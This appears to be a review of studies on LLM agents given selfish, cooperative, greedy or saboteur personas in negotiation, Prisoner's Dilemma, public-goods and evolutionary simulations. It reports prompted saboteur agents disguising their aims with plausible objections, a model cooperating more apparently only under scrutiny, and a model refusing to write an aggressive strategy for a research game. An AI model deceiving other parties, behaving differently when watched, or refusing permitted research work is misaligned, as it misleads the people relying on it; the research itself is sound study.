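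Switching from the paragraph to the list usually changed cooperation more when a model played a copy of itself than when it played scripted opponents. The switch changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points across four scripted opponents and by 75 points against another GPT-5.2. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude (by 46 points) and Gemini (by 29), but smaller for DeepSeek (by 9). One would expect some increase, because both players switch format at once and each reacts to the other's defections.

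Both the payoff study and the format study tested Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing "selfish" with "cooperative" raised its cooperation by about 21 points at the larger payoffs, while reformatting a single persona changed it by 78 points. The comparison is rough, because the games differ and the payoff study varied the two players' personas independently. Even so, it makes a 20-point persona effect measured with only one wording hard to trust.

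The three formats do not match perfectly. In the paragraph, "while staying competitive" is a closing phrase, but in the list "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate item, which may give competitiveness more weight. Ye and colleagues also used only one persona in this test, so they could not compare the effect of changing its format with the effect of changing the character.

### Separating the persona from its wording

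To make that comparison, a researcher needs several wordings of each persona. Suppose she writes a selfish and a cooperative persona in four formats each, runs 30 games with each of the eight texts, and finds these cooperation rates (the numbers are invented):

| Format | Selfish | Cooperative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 71% | 98% | +27 |
| Bulleted list | 40% | 87% | +47 |
| One line | 12% | 62% | +50 |
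| Table | 5% | 25% | +20 |
| Average | 32% | 68% | +36 |

The personas differ by 36 points on average, but the four selfish texts differ among themselves by as much as 66 and the four cooperative ones by as much as 73. With only one text per persona, the measured difference could have been anywhere from +93 (selfish table, cooperative paragraph) to −46 (selfish paragraph, cooperative table). Running more games would only have made the estimate for those two texts more precise.

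She used the same four formats for both personas, so she can compare the personas within each format. Cooperation is higher with the cooperative persona in all four, by an average of 36 points with a standard error of about 7. If she treated the texts as two unrelated groups of four, the standard error would be about 22, too large to support a conclusion. She can claim that the cooperative persona raises cooperation, but not that selfish agents cooperate 32% of the time, because that figure depends almost entirely on which formats she chose.

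Phelps and Russell's three biographies per stance were a step in this direction, but three is few. Six texts can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if every cooperative text produced more cooperation than every selfish one, a two-sided permutation test that ignores the pairing would give a p-value of 0.1.

She can also test payoffs in the same design by repeating all eight texts with payoffs under which cooperation no longer makes sense. She could then compare the effects of persona, wording and payoffs on one scale. None of the studies above varied all three together. Doing so would be worthwhile because, in the payoff study, averaging the persona effect over all ten factors would have hidden the reversals in Claude and Gemini.

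### When the persona wins over the payoffs

Suppose a ministry simulates how manufacturers would respond if it abolished a carbon tax. If the simulated industrialist invests in clean production with or without the tax, the result comes from how the persona was written, not from the payoffs, and the ministry may mistake it for a forecast. Manoranjan and Gaikwad therefore call the choice of persona a governance decision, and ask developers to document it and test several configurations. In one of their stories, a trade embargo makes clean production impossible. An industrialist that still chose it would be ignoring the facts rather than sacrificing profit for the environment.

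Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need more such tests, and that simulations that guide policy need the most. To the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to small choices, they reply that other fields have developed standard checks for this, while simulations with language models still lack them. If a full audit costs too much, they say, researchers can test the choices most likely to affect their claim and report which ones they left untested.

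People depart from equilibrium whenever they cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so doing so is not in itself a fault. Manoranjan and Gaikwad compared their agents with the payoffs, not with human players, so their results cannot show whether personas made the agents less like people.

When an agent acts on somebody's behalf, the whole purpose of its persona can be to make it ignore the payoffs. A company that tells its purchasing agent never to buy from suppliers that dump waste needs the agent to obey even when those suppliers are cheaper. Manoranjan and Gaikwad accept this, writing that personas hinder agents meant to respond to incentives but support agents meant to hold values. This is also consistent with game theory, because a persona can change what the player wants, as the half-a-dollar persona does.

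This defence works only if the agent acts on the values in its persona. In one recession story, a Qwen 7B industrialist chose clean production and cited corporate responsibility, although its persona favoured profit and mentioned scandals only because they might bring regulation. GPT-5.2 was supposed to maximise its payoff, but its payoff fell by half when its persona was rewritten as a list. Both results are a problem for people who run simulations and people who own agents, because both groups need an agent to play the same way whether its persona is a paragraph or a list.

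## What happens when selfish and cooperative agents share a group?

In most of the games so far, a player faced one partner or a group whose members all had the same persona. When a group mixes personas, its members' average disposition is a poor predictor of how the group will do. One greedy negotiator among six barely changes that average but may still ruin the talks if it makes the final offer.

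### One greedy party among six

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six GPT-4 agents negotiate a building project, such as a coastal sports zone. A company wants to build it, a ministry would help pay for it, and the other four parties, including a green group and a trade union, have their own demands. The parties must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has private scores for every option and a minimum total it can accept. The company opens, the agents take 24 turns in random order, and then the company alone names the final deal. The deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, which only 55 of the 720 possible deals do.

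The researchers wrote three dispositions into the prompts. Compromising agents prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal and try to accommodate the others. Greedy agents also want a deal, but push for as many of their own points as possible. An adversary gains most if the talks fail, and its prompt suggests isolating one party by proposing deals that the others might support. No agent knows the others' instructions.

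When all six agents were compromising, 81% of negotiation games ended in a successful deal. The rate fell to 57% when the green group was greedy, and to 27% when the company, which leads the talks, was greedy.

One sample game shows how a greedy member can make a deal fail without refusing anything. The green group, which gave up little itself, wanted the project to improve the environment, and the others went along. To please it, the company, a compromiser that needed at least 55 points, proposed a final deal worth only 49 to itself. Merely preserving the environment would have given the company 56 points, enough to meet its minimum.

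The adversary lowered the success rate to 63% when it chose its own target and to 58% when the researchers named one. The other agents often noticed that its proposals were out of line and stuck with the majority. The adversary did better when its wishes matched those of the company and the ministry, because the three could then outweigh the target. Part of the drop may come from a stricter definition of success. With an adversary, a deal had to suit all five other parties, whereas in the compromising games any one of the four parties without a veto could lose out.

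### What the replication confirmed

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both models date from 2024, so the replication tests whether the results extend beyond GPT-4 but not whether they hold for current models. The table gives the share of games that ended in a successful deal.

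| Group | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Green group greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Leading company greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two of the company's allies greedy | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Adversary, own choice of target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Adversary, given a target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

In the newer models, games with a greedy green group ended in a deal more often, and an adversary did not lower the success rate. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have conceded earlier when they faced a greedy one. With about 20 games per cell, two rates have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so chance could also explain both GPT-4's fall from 81% to 57% and GPT-4o mini's rise from 55% to 80%.

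The effect of which party is greedy is better supported. In all three models, a greedy company did more damage than a greedy green group, by 30, 35 and 45 points. Both setups have one greedy and five compromising personas and differ only in who has the last word.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues say they confirmed the original claim that greedy and adversarial agents harm the group, but their results only partly support it. The greedy agent kept a higher score for itself in both models, but the group suffered clearly only when Qwen's leader, or all of its agents, were greedy. They also found that the original scoring script lowered the company's minimum by 10 points in every game, which could have inflated GPT-4's rates. The sample deal worth 49 points would have met the lowered minimum. For GPT-4o mini, the success rate of a group made up entirely of compromising agents ranged from 5% to 65%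 depending on the reasoning steps requested in the prompt, a wider range than the personas produced.

### A hard bargainer next to a saboteur

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, adapted the game to five parties who vote on each proposal. A deal needs four of the five votes, and if none passes within 15 rounds, the talks end. The prompts give each agent one of three dispositions. General agents accept a deal that clears their minimum and protects their main priorities. Hard bargainers hold out for more and concede only when the others seem unlikely to offer it. The saboteur wants no deal and hides this by raising plausible objections.

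In games between two general agents, two hard bargainers and a saboteur, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in 47% of 200 games and Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%, although every game had at least eight deals that suited all four parties other than the saboteur. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal about 95% of the time with the same roles, but in about 15% of GPT-5.4 Mini's deals, at least one party accepted less than its own minimum.

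The two difficult personas did so much damage together because the voting rule allows only one refusal, and the saboteur uses it up. Every other party then has a veto without knowing it. Gemini's hard bargainers refused 72% of the proposals that cleared their minimums and Grok's refused 81%, so only 9% (Gemini) and 11% (Grok) of the honest parties' proposals that suited all four of them passed. Without a saboteur, a deal would still pass if one hard bargainer refused it.

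The agents usually identified the saboteur. In some runs, each agent rated the others' trustworthiness after every game and carried the ratings into the next. By the fifth game, the saboteur ranked last in at least 82% of these ratings. Yet when a hard bargainer's refusal sank a deal, it had reasoned that its own vote had become decisive in only 0.8% of cases. Access to the ratings alone did not significantly raise the number of deals. Advice on how to use them raised Grok's deal rate by up to 12 points over the version without ratings, and by up to 23 points in a second set of games with one hard bargainer and three general agents. The same advice with every rating fixed at 0.5 gave no reliable gain.

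Without ratings, Gemini reached fewer deals in that second set (36.5%) than in the first, although the group had fewer hard bargainers. The drop does not show that general agents are worse at agreeing, because Sarker and colleagues rewrote the private points for the second set to keep agreement from becoming automatic.

### Altruists who starved

Cooperation can also fail because agents take too little. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), ten villagers fish from one lake. Each round, every villager chooses how hard to fish and then eats a fixed amount. A villager whose savings fall below zero starves. The remaining fish multiply, fastest when the lake is half full. With the listed capacity of 300 fish, the lake can supply at most 15 a round in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one. The villagers have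 to learn this from results.

Each agent began with a one-line motto for its type, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for altruists or "Take as much as you can before others do" for selfish agents. The population was all altruistic, all selfish or evenly split. In every round, the agents could also punish one another, revise their personal strategies and vote on a shared policy.

Gupta and colleagues first ran simple programs in place of language models. The altruistic programs started out fishing at 20 to 50% of full effort, and the selfish ones at 70 to 100%. In the harsh setting, altruistic groups lasted longest. In the rich setting, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones. Members of the altruistic groups could starve even when the lake was full of fish.

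Seven language models followed part of this pattern. In the harsh setting, groups running on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when altruistic, while smaller models soon emptied the lake whatever their mottos. In the rich setting, the smaller models often lasted longer when selfish, and some altruistic groups starved. Mixed groups were not consistently best. Gupta and colleagues argue that variety helps the programs because they copy richer neighbours and so have more strategies to choose from, whereas the language models only read about their neighbours' results and tend to stay close to their first motto.

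The mix of personas mattered much less than the model. In the rich setting, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival and the mix for 2%. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit of 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually stopped near 30 whatever their starting mottos. The evidence in that setting for a contrast between small and large models is also weaker than the descriptions suggest, because a test found no significant difference between models in the effect of the mix (p = 0.449).

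Group averages can also mislead because of how the study measures survival. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first villager dies, so one altruist who starves ends the run even if the other nine villagers are well fed.

The programs' results are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about who punishes more. Its text describes altruists as punishing more, but its list of settings gives altruists a 0 to 10% chance of punishing a violator and selfish villagers a 40 to 50% chance. If the list is right, selfish groups were also more likely to punish violators, and some of their success may come from enforcement.

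### Players who always give

Hu and colleagues put one or two scripted players into groups of ten in their Public Goods Game. These "anchors" contributed all their wealth to the pool every round, whatever the others did. The remaining players ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also varied whether players saw each member's contribution or only the average, and whether they knew the game had ten rounds. They ran every combination three times, including groups without anchors, for a total of 108 sessions.

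Without anchors, players typically started by giving about 55% of their wealth, and the share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. With one anchor the share barely fell, and with two it rose by about 1 point a round. Making individual contributions public helped about as much as one anchor. *SODE* (2026) cites earlier work in which steady cooperators likewise kept cooperation from collapsing near the end of a game.

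Anchors earn less than the other players when they produce this effect. If two anchors give everything in the first round and the other eight players give 55%, each anchor ends that round with 19.2 tokens and each of the others with 23.7.

To find out why the others gave more, Hu and colleagues asked every player to predict the average contribution of the rest. With two anchors, players underestimated the group by 5 points more than in groups without anchors, and their own contributions fell 4.1 points further below their predictions. They interpret the larger gap between prediction and contribution as free-riding, and argue that the safety net made players less willing to give.

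The two reported effects add up to 9.1 points, and simple arithmetic could produce a gap of about that size. Suppose that eight ordinary players each give 60% and two anchors each give 100%. For each ordinary player, the other nine give 68.9% on average, so the player is 8.9 points below that average. Without the anchors, there would be no gap. How the gap divides between pessimism and free-riding is still informative, but the gap itself is not evidence that the anchors made anyone less willing to give.

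The better evidence comes from an eleventh round, in which each player kept only a summary of its earlier beliefs and played one game with nine strangers and no anchors. On the whole, players from groups with anchors gave no more than players from groups without them. Gemini still gave a lot, DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little, except after public games with two anchors, when it gave more. Hu and colleagues attribute this exception to a show of cooperation under scrutiny.

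So the ordinary players seem mostly to have reacted to the group they were in. This is less damning than the paper's conclusion that their compliance was superficial. Players who cooperate because others do have good reason to stop when the game has one round, the partners are strangers and nobody can repay a gift. The test shows that the anchors did not turn the ordinary players into unconditional altruists, but a group that keeps its anchors does not need them to be.

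### Numbers, early rounds and penalties

The effect of selfish members on a group is not necessarily proportional to their number. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) mixes models instead of personas in groups of five that contribute to a common pool. Qwen agents defect completely when grouped only with each other, but four Claude agents kept a group with one Qwen agent at 99.5% cooperation for 20 rounds. In groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, which also defects, those two models drifted towards giving nothing. Adding an elected manager with the power to enforce contributions brought cooperation in all six mixed groups to 99 or 100% without changing their members.

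Early selfishness can also outweigh later cooperation. If Gupta and colleagues' ten villagers fish the harsh lake down to 30 fish, it regrows by only 5.4 in the next round, about half a fish each, even if they have all become altruists by then. The rich lake would regrow by 16.2. Personas can shift during a game too, as when Chang and colleagues' default players picked up traits from a malicious partner, so the group's average at the start may not describe it for long.

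Cooperative members can restrain selfish ones only if they have a way to do so and are willing to use it. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment among their programs at round 15, cooperation declined and the lake emptied faster. But punishment is itself a social dilemma. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, each token a player spends on punishment takes 3 from the target, and everyone gains if the target then contributes more, so each player has an incentive to let someone else do the punishing.

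Language models may also punish cooperators more than free riders. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raises people's final contributions in a Public Goods Game by about 12 tokens. In its simulations, punishment did not raise contributions at any model size. In models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who contributed more received more punishment, so a group of such agents could punish the altruists it depends on.

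## Which attitudes spread when agents copy the most successful?

Experiments with a fixed mix of personas show how well a selfish agent does, but not whether its owner would keep using it. If owners can see which agents score highest, they will probably switch to those, which changes the mix. Evolutionary simulations model this switching by starting with several attitudes, letting the agents play, and copying high-scoring attitudes more often than low-scoring ones. An attitude can outscore every partner it meets and still die out, because its rivals may score higher when they play one another.

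### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one of three attitude prompts: aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The models wrote complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in plain language, rather than choosing each move, and GPT-4o turned each strategy into a Python program. Earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time often miss simple patterns, such as a partner that copies their moves. Using programs also lets owners inspect them beforehand.

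Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude in each of three prompt styles. The default style explained the game and asked for a strategy. The refine style had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The prose style disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and later asked for a version that fitted the game. One of these situations, about scientists who could share or hide their findings, was dropped because Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, though it did not object when the setting was commercial engineering.

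Every match lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Aggressive strategies usually opened with defection. Cooperative and neutral strategies opened with cooperation and then played roughly like tit-for-tat, so they were almost impossible to tell apart. Phelps and Russell's control and cooperative characters also behaved much like each other. The table shows the average points per round for GPT-4o's default strategies, with the player being scored in the columns and its partner in the rows.

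| Partner | Aggressive player | Cooperative player | Neutral player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral** | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive player outscores any cooperative partner, by 2.09 to 1.55. But two cooperative players earn 3 each, which an aggressive player never does.

### One step of the Moran process

To see which attitude would take over, Willis and colleagues used the Moran process, a model from population genetics. They started with 12 players, each with an attitude. In every match, each player used a strategy drawn at random from the 25 for its attitude. After all the players had met, the program picked one player to copy, with probability proportional to its total score, and the copy replaced a player chosen with equal probability from the whole group. Attitudes that disappeared could not return,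 and the process repeated until all 12 players had the same one.

Suppose there are four players of each attitude, with the payoffs above. An aggressive player meets three other aggressive players, four cooperative ones and four neutral ones, so its total is 3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.8. A cooperative player's total is 27.2 and a neutral player's is 27.1. The four aggressive players have 29.6% of all the points, so the program has a 29.6% chance of copying one of them. It has a 33.3% chance of removing one. The number of aggressive players therefore has about a 20% chance of rising and about a 23% chance of falling, and otherwise stays the same.

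That is a small bias, but it accumulates over dozens of steps. Let *γⱼ* be a cooperative player's score divided by an aggressive player's score when *j* of the 12 players are aggressive, treating neutral players as cooperative. If *i* players are aggressive at the start, the chance that all 12 end up aggressive is

(1 + *γ*₁ + *γ*₁*γ*₂ + … + *γ*₁…*γᵢ*₋₁) / (1 + *γ*₁ + *γ*₁*γ*₂ + … + *γ*₁…*γ*₁₁)

If the scores are always equal, every *γ* is 1 and the chance that aggression takes over by luck alone is *i*/12, the aggressive players' starting share. The review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that for a single player in a population of *N*, this chance is 1/*N*. With GPT-4o's payoffs and four aggressive players at the start, the formula gives about 21%, compared with 33% from luck. Aggression took over in 14% of the actual runs, which is close enough to the formula's 21%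 for 100 runs.

### A head start and a slip of the hand

Willis and colleagues also started some runs with eight aggressive players and two with each of the other two attitudes. With GPT-4o's payoffs, all three attitudes score almost exactly the same in this mix, 21.4 points. With seven aggressive players, the other attitudes score more. With nine, the aggressive players score more, because they mostly meet each other and earn 1.81, while a cooperative player earns 1.55 against them.

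Each entry in the next table is the percentage of 100 runs that ended with 12 aggressive players. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of turning into the opposite one.

| Model and prompt style | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
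| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |
| Luck alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without noise, runs that started from a balanced population ended in aggression less often than chance would predict, for both models and every prompt style. The rest ended cooperative or neutral. With the default prompt, 53% of GPT-4o's runs ended cooperative and 33% neutral, compared with 49% and 47% of Claude's. Claude's aggressive strategies are easier to displace than GPT-4o's because they defected so much against cooperative strategies that both players earned only about 1.4 points a round.

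A head start matters because aggressive players lose less from their aggression when they are in the majority. By the same formula, a single cooperative player among 11 aggressive GPT-4o players takes over about 8% of the time, the same as by chance, while a single aggressive player among 11 cooperative ones takes over about 3% of the time. Cooperation has more trouble getting started in larger populations. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* concludes that a population of tit-for-tat players is stable, but tit-for-tat cannot spread among defectors.

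Noise hurts cooperative strategies because other players can mistake an accidental defection for a deliberate one. Two strict tit-for-tat players whose moves sometimes flip eventually spend equal time in all four outcomes of the game, averaging 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Under the default prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies did slightly worse, at 2.07, while GPT-4o's earned 2.62.

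The payoffs in Willis and colleagues' study suggest that noise helps aggression spread by narrowing the score gaps between attitudes. They propose instead that noise disguises aggression, because a partner can't be sure a defection was deliberate. With noise, aggressive strategies still scored no better than the others against any opponent, but the gaps were smaller. For Claude's refined strategies, the three attitudes' scores were within about 3% of each other even when eight players were aggressive. When scores are that close, chance decides most runs, and each attitude wins about as often as its starting share. So noise moved the share of runs that ended aggressive towards 33% when the population started balanced, and mostly towards 67% when it started aggressive. GPT-4o's default strategies also fit this explanation, although noise lowered their share of aggressive endings from 66% to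 59%, by removing the tipping point.

### The same test on newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment on four models released in 2025 and 2026, with 500 runs for each condition. The table gives the percentages for the default prompt.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive: ended aggressive / cooperative / neutral | 4 of 12, noise: aggressive | 8 of 12: aggressive | 8 of 12, noise: aggressive |
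|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 53 / 45 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 49 / 49 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 49 / 48 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 42 / 45 | 31 | 36 | 63 |

Zúñiga Bolívar counts ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style as favouring cooperation, because cooperative endings were the most common from a balanced start without noise. That count means little, since cooperative and neutral strategies again played almost identically. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception only because four more of its 500 runs ended neutral than cooperative. The aggressive share is more informative, and it was below 33% for all 12 combinations.

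Cooperative strategies from newer models also seem harder to exploit. With GPT-4o's default prompt, cooperative strategies cooperated in 37% of rounds against aggressive ones, which cooperated in 26%. With all four newer models, the two rates were within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other, so both sides earned the same, even though the aggressive player lowered its partner's score.

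Gemini 2.5 Flash lost this protection when the game was disguised. Under the prose prompt, its aggressive strategies earned 1.80 points a round against cooperative ones, which earned 0.99. It was also the only model for which aggression clearly did better than chance. In runs with noise and eight aggressive players at the start, 77% ended aggressive under the prose prompt and 73% under the refine prompt. The refine prompt also left its cooperative strategies exploitable.

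The 500 runs make these percentages precise for the strategies that Zúñiga Bolívar collected, but another 75 strategies from the same model could give different percentages. For example, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets in the paper's first version mistakenly contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. Once both were complete, the most common ending for one of them changed from neutral to cooperative. Each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, whereas GPT-4o had coded everything in the earlier study, so a model's results depend partly on the code it wrote.

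### When "aggressive" strategies cooperate

Under the default prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest share of aggressive endings among the four newer models, at 14% compared with 2% for the others. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. But its aggressive strategies were the mildest, cooperating in 41% of rounds with each other and 63% with cooperative partners. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated in less than 1% and about 3% of rounds, respectively.

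Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies survived because they were mild. They earned 2.40 points a round against a cooperative partner, compared with 1.08 for GPT-5.4 Mini's, so the program was more likely to copy them. An "aggressive" outcome therefore differs greatly between the two models. Twelve aggressive Gemini players average 1.99 points a round with each other, about halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, while twelve aggressive GPT-5.4 Mini players average 1.02.

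The same problem affects both studies' warning that asking a model to refine its strategies makes aggression more viable and so more dangerous. Refinement raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs that ended aggressive from 2% to 23% when the population started balanced, and from 12% to 59% when eight players started aggressive. But its refined aggressive strategies averaged 2.43 points with each other, while its default ones averaged 1.00, the score for constant defection. A population taken over by the refined strategies would be much better off than one taken over by the default ones. If the worry is a society of agents that exploit each other, the final population's cooperation rate and payoffs matter more than the name of the attitude that won.

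### Personality descriptions that mutate

Because the Moran process never adds a new attitude, a population that becomes cooperative stays cooperative. In the 2023 model by Suzuki and Arita, new personalities could appear in any generation. Each of 30 agents had a personality description of about a dozen words, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals". From this description, Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter open model, generated a move for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds, and these moves became the agent's fixed strategy.

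In every generation, all the agents played 20-round games against each other, and each move had a 5% chance of flipping. The next generation inherited each description with a probability proportional to its average payoff. In 5% of cases, Llama 2 rephrased the inherited description to make it slightly more cooperative or slightly more selfish.

Over 1,000 generations, cooperation rose and fell without settling. In the run that Suzuki and Arita describe in detail, it stayed near 20% for about 300 generations, passed 70% around generation 650, crashed to about 10% and then recovered. The kind populations did not last even though the payoffs favoured cooperation more than in the attitude studies, with mutual cooperation earning 4 points instead of 3.

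The words in the descriptions help explain the crashes. Agents with "warmhearted" or "generosity" in their descriptions cooperated more than 90% of the time. Agents described as "team-oriented" cooperated while their partner defected in 79% of rounds, and "thrill-seeker" agents defected while their partner cooperated in 71%. When a population becomes trusting and doesn't retaliate, agents whose reworded descriptions make them selfish can easily exploit it, as constant defectors exploited agreeable personas in earlier experiments.

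"Thrill-seeker" had the highest average payoff of any word, at 4.01 points. This does not show that it was the best description to have, because the average covers only the generations in which the word existed, and it may have appeared just when there were many trusting agents to exploit. The opposite way of playing also did well. "Propensity", which came from "Cooperative Team Player with a Propensity for Selflessness", averaged 3.67 points, mostly from mutual cooperation.

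### Hundreds of agents and three shared resources

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can punish a cheat directly. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved to games with up to 256 players, in which that is much harder. Six models wrote strategies under the prompt "collective" or "exploitative", which a revised version of the study replaced with "selfish" and similar words. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games of 20 rounds:

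- In a Public Goods Game, each contribution doubles and is shared by the group, and a player who contributes nothing keeps 1 point.
- In the Collective Risk Dilemma, everybody gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and a player who does not contribute keeps 1 point either way.
- In the Common Pool Resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, such as a forest, and each round they choose to take a little or a lot.

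The researchers then varied how many group members had selfish strategies and measured welfare, the average payoff per player. In the Public Goods Game, all-selfish groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 strategies earned the minimum possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini groups did no better than all-selfish groups until most members had collective strategies. DeepSeek R1 did well even in all-selfish groups, because its selfish strategies would cooperate.

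Welfare did not always fall as the selfish share grew. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, groups of Claude and Gemini strategies did best when about half the members were collective, because only half the group needs to contribute and any further contribution is wasted. GPT-5 Mini's groups of 16 or more failed badly, partly because some strategies assumed that players would take turns contributing, although the prompt ruled this out. When others did not take their turns, these strategies defected to punish them.

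The stock in the Common Pool Resource game is the least forgiving. At full stock, a restrained player takes 2 points and a greedy one 4. If everyone is restrained, the stock regrows completely. If everyone is greedy, it is gone after one round. The rules give the following totals over 20 rounds for a group of four whose members never change their behaviour:

| Greedy players out of four | Each greedy player | Each restrained player |
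|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 46 | 23 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | – |

A greedy player always gets twice as much as a restrained one in the same group. But a restrained player in a group with no greedy members gets more than three times as much as a greedy player who shares a group with another greedy player.

### Why larger groups turned selfish

To find out which agents people would end up choosing, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the six models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, the users' agents played in random groups of 4 or 64. The 64 highest-scoring users kept their agents. Each of the others copied the model and attitude of another user, picked with probability proportional to payoff, and sometimes switched at random. A run ended when 75% of users had the same combination or after 200 generations. The table shows the attitude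 of the most common combination at the end, which was the same in all 100 runs of each condition. Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Welfare | Groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods Game | Selfish | 20% | Selfish | 12% |
| Collective Risk Dilemma | Selfish | 52% | Selfish | 20% |
| Common Pool Resource | Collective | 73% | Selfish | 5% |

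Willis and colleagues explain the one collective result by group selection. If half of the users have collective agents, a collective agent in a group of four has a one in eight chance that its three partners are all collective. Such a group keeps its stock and earns far more than the others, so many users copy its members. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are collective is practically zero. Every group has about the same mix, and within each group the greedy agents earn twice as much as the restrained ones.

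The result for groups of four is less certain than it looks in the table, because no combination reached 75% of the users in any of those runs. The most common combination may have had well under half of the users. The pattern holds up in the revised version, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. When each agent played 16 games per generation in the Common Pool Resource game, collective agents ended with 54% of the users in groups of four and 20% in groups of 64, and welfare fell from 90% to 14%.

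The collective share also depended on how strongly users reacted to payoffs. In groups of four in the same game, strong selection cut it to 12%, while weak selection left it at 61%. Yet welfare was higher under strong selection, 94% against 83%, because the selfish strategies that took over came from Gemini and cooperated enough to sustain the stock. As with Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies, the attitude's name was a poor guide to the population's behavior. Similarly, in the Common Pool Resource game, strategies written under the prompt "collective" were closer to the selfish ones than to those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

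### Squaring the two results

Cooperative strategies tend to win the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations, but selfish ones win most of the larger games. Zúñiga Bolívar notes this conflict and asks whether it comes from how agents copy each other or from the size of the population.

The copying rule is unlikely to be the main cause. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) compares the Moran process with one in which a player compares payoffs with another and is more likely to copy a higher scorer, much like the rule in the revised study of hundreds of agents. When payoff differences have little influence on copying, a given strategy has the same chance of taking over under both processes. Population size cannot explain everything either. The simulated population had 512 users whether they played in groups of 4 or 64, yet play in the Common Pool Resource game still turned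 from collective to selfish.

Retaliation fits the evidence better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who stops cooperating cuts a defector's payoff from 5 points to 1. In a Public Goods Game with 64 players, a player who stops contributing lowers the defector's payoff by only 2/64, or about 0.03 points, and lowers every cooperative player's payoff by the same amount. Tit-for-tat works in a pair because the punishment is large and falls on the defector. Even in groups of four, the defector loses only half a point, and agents in the Public Goods Game became selfish there too.

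This may also explain why newer models look better in one study and worse in the other. When the models were told to be aggressive, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies cooperated with each other in 21% of rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's never did. The newer model follows the hostile instruction more completely. In a pair, two players who always defect earn only 1 point each a round, so other strategies soon replace theirs. In a large group, nobody can punish the same strategy for defecting, and Claude Haiku 4.5's selfish strategies, which almost always defected, won nearly every run with 64 players.

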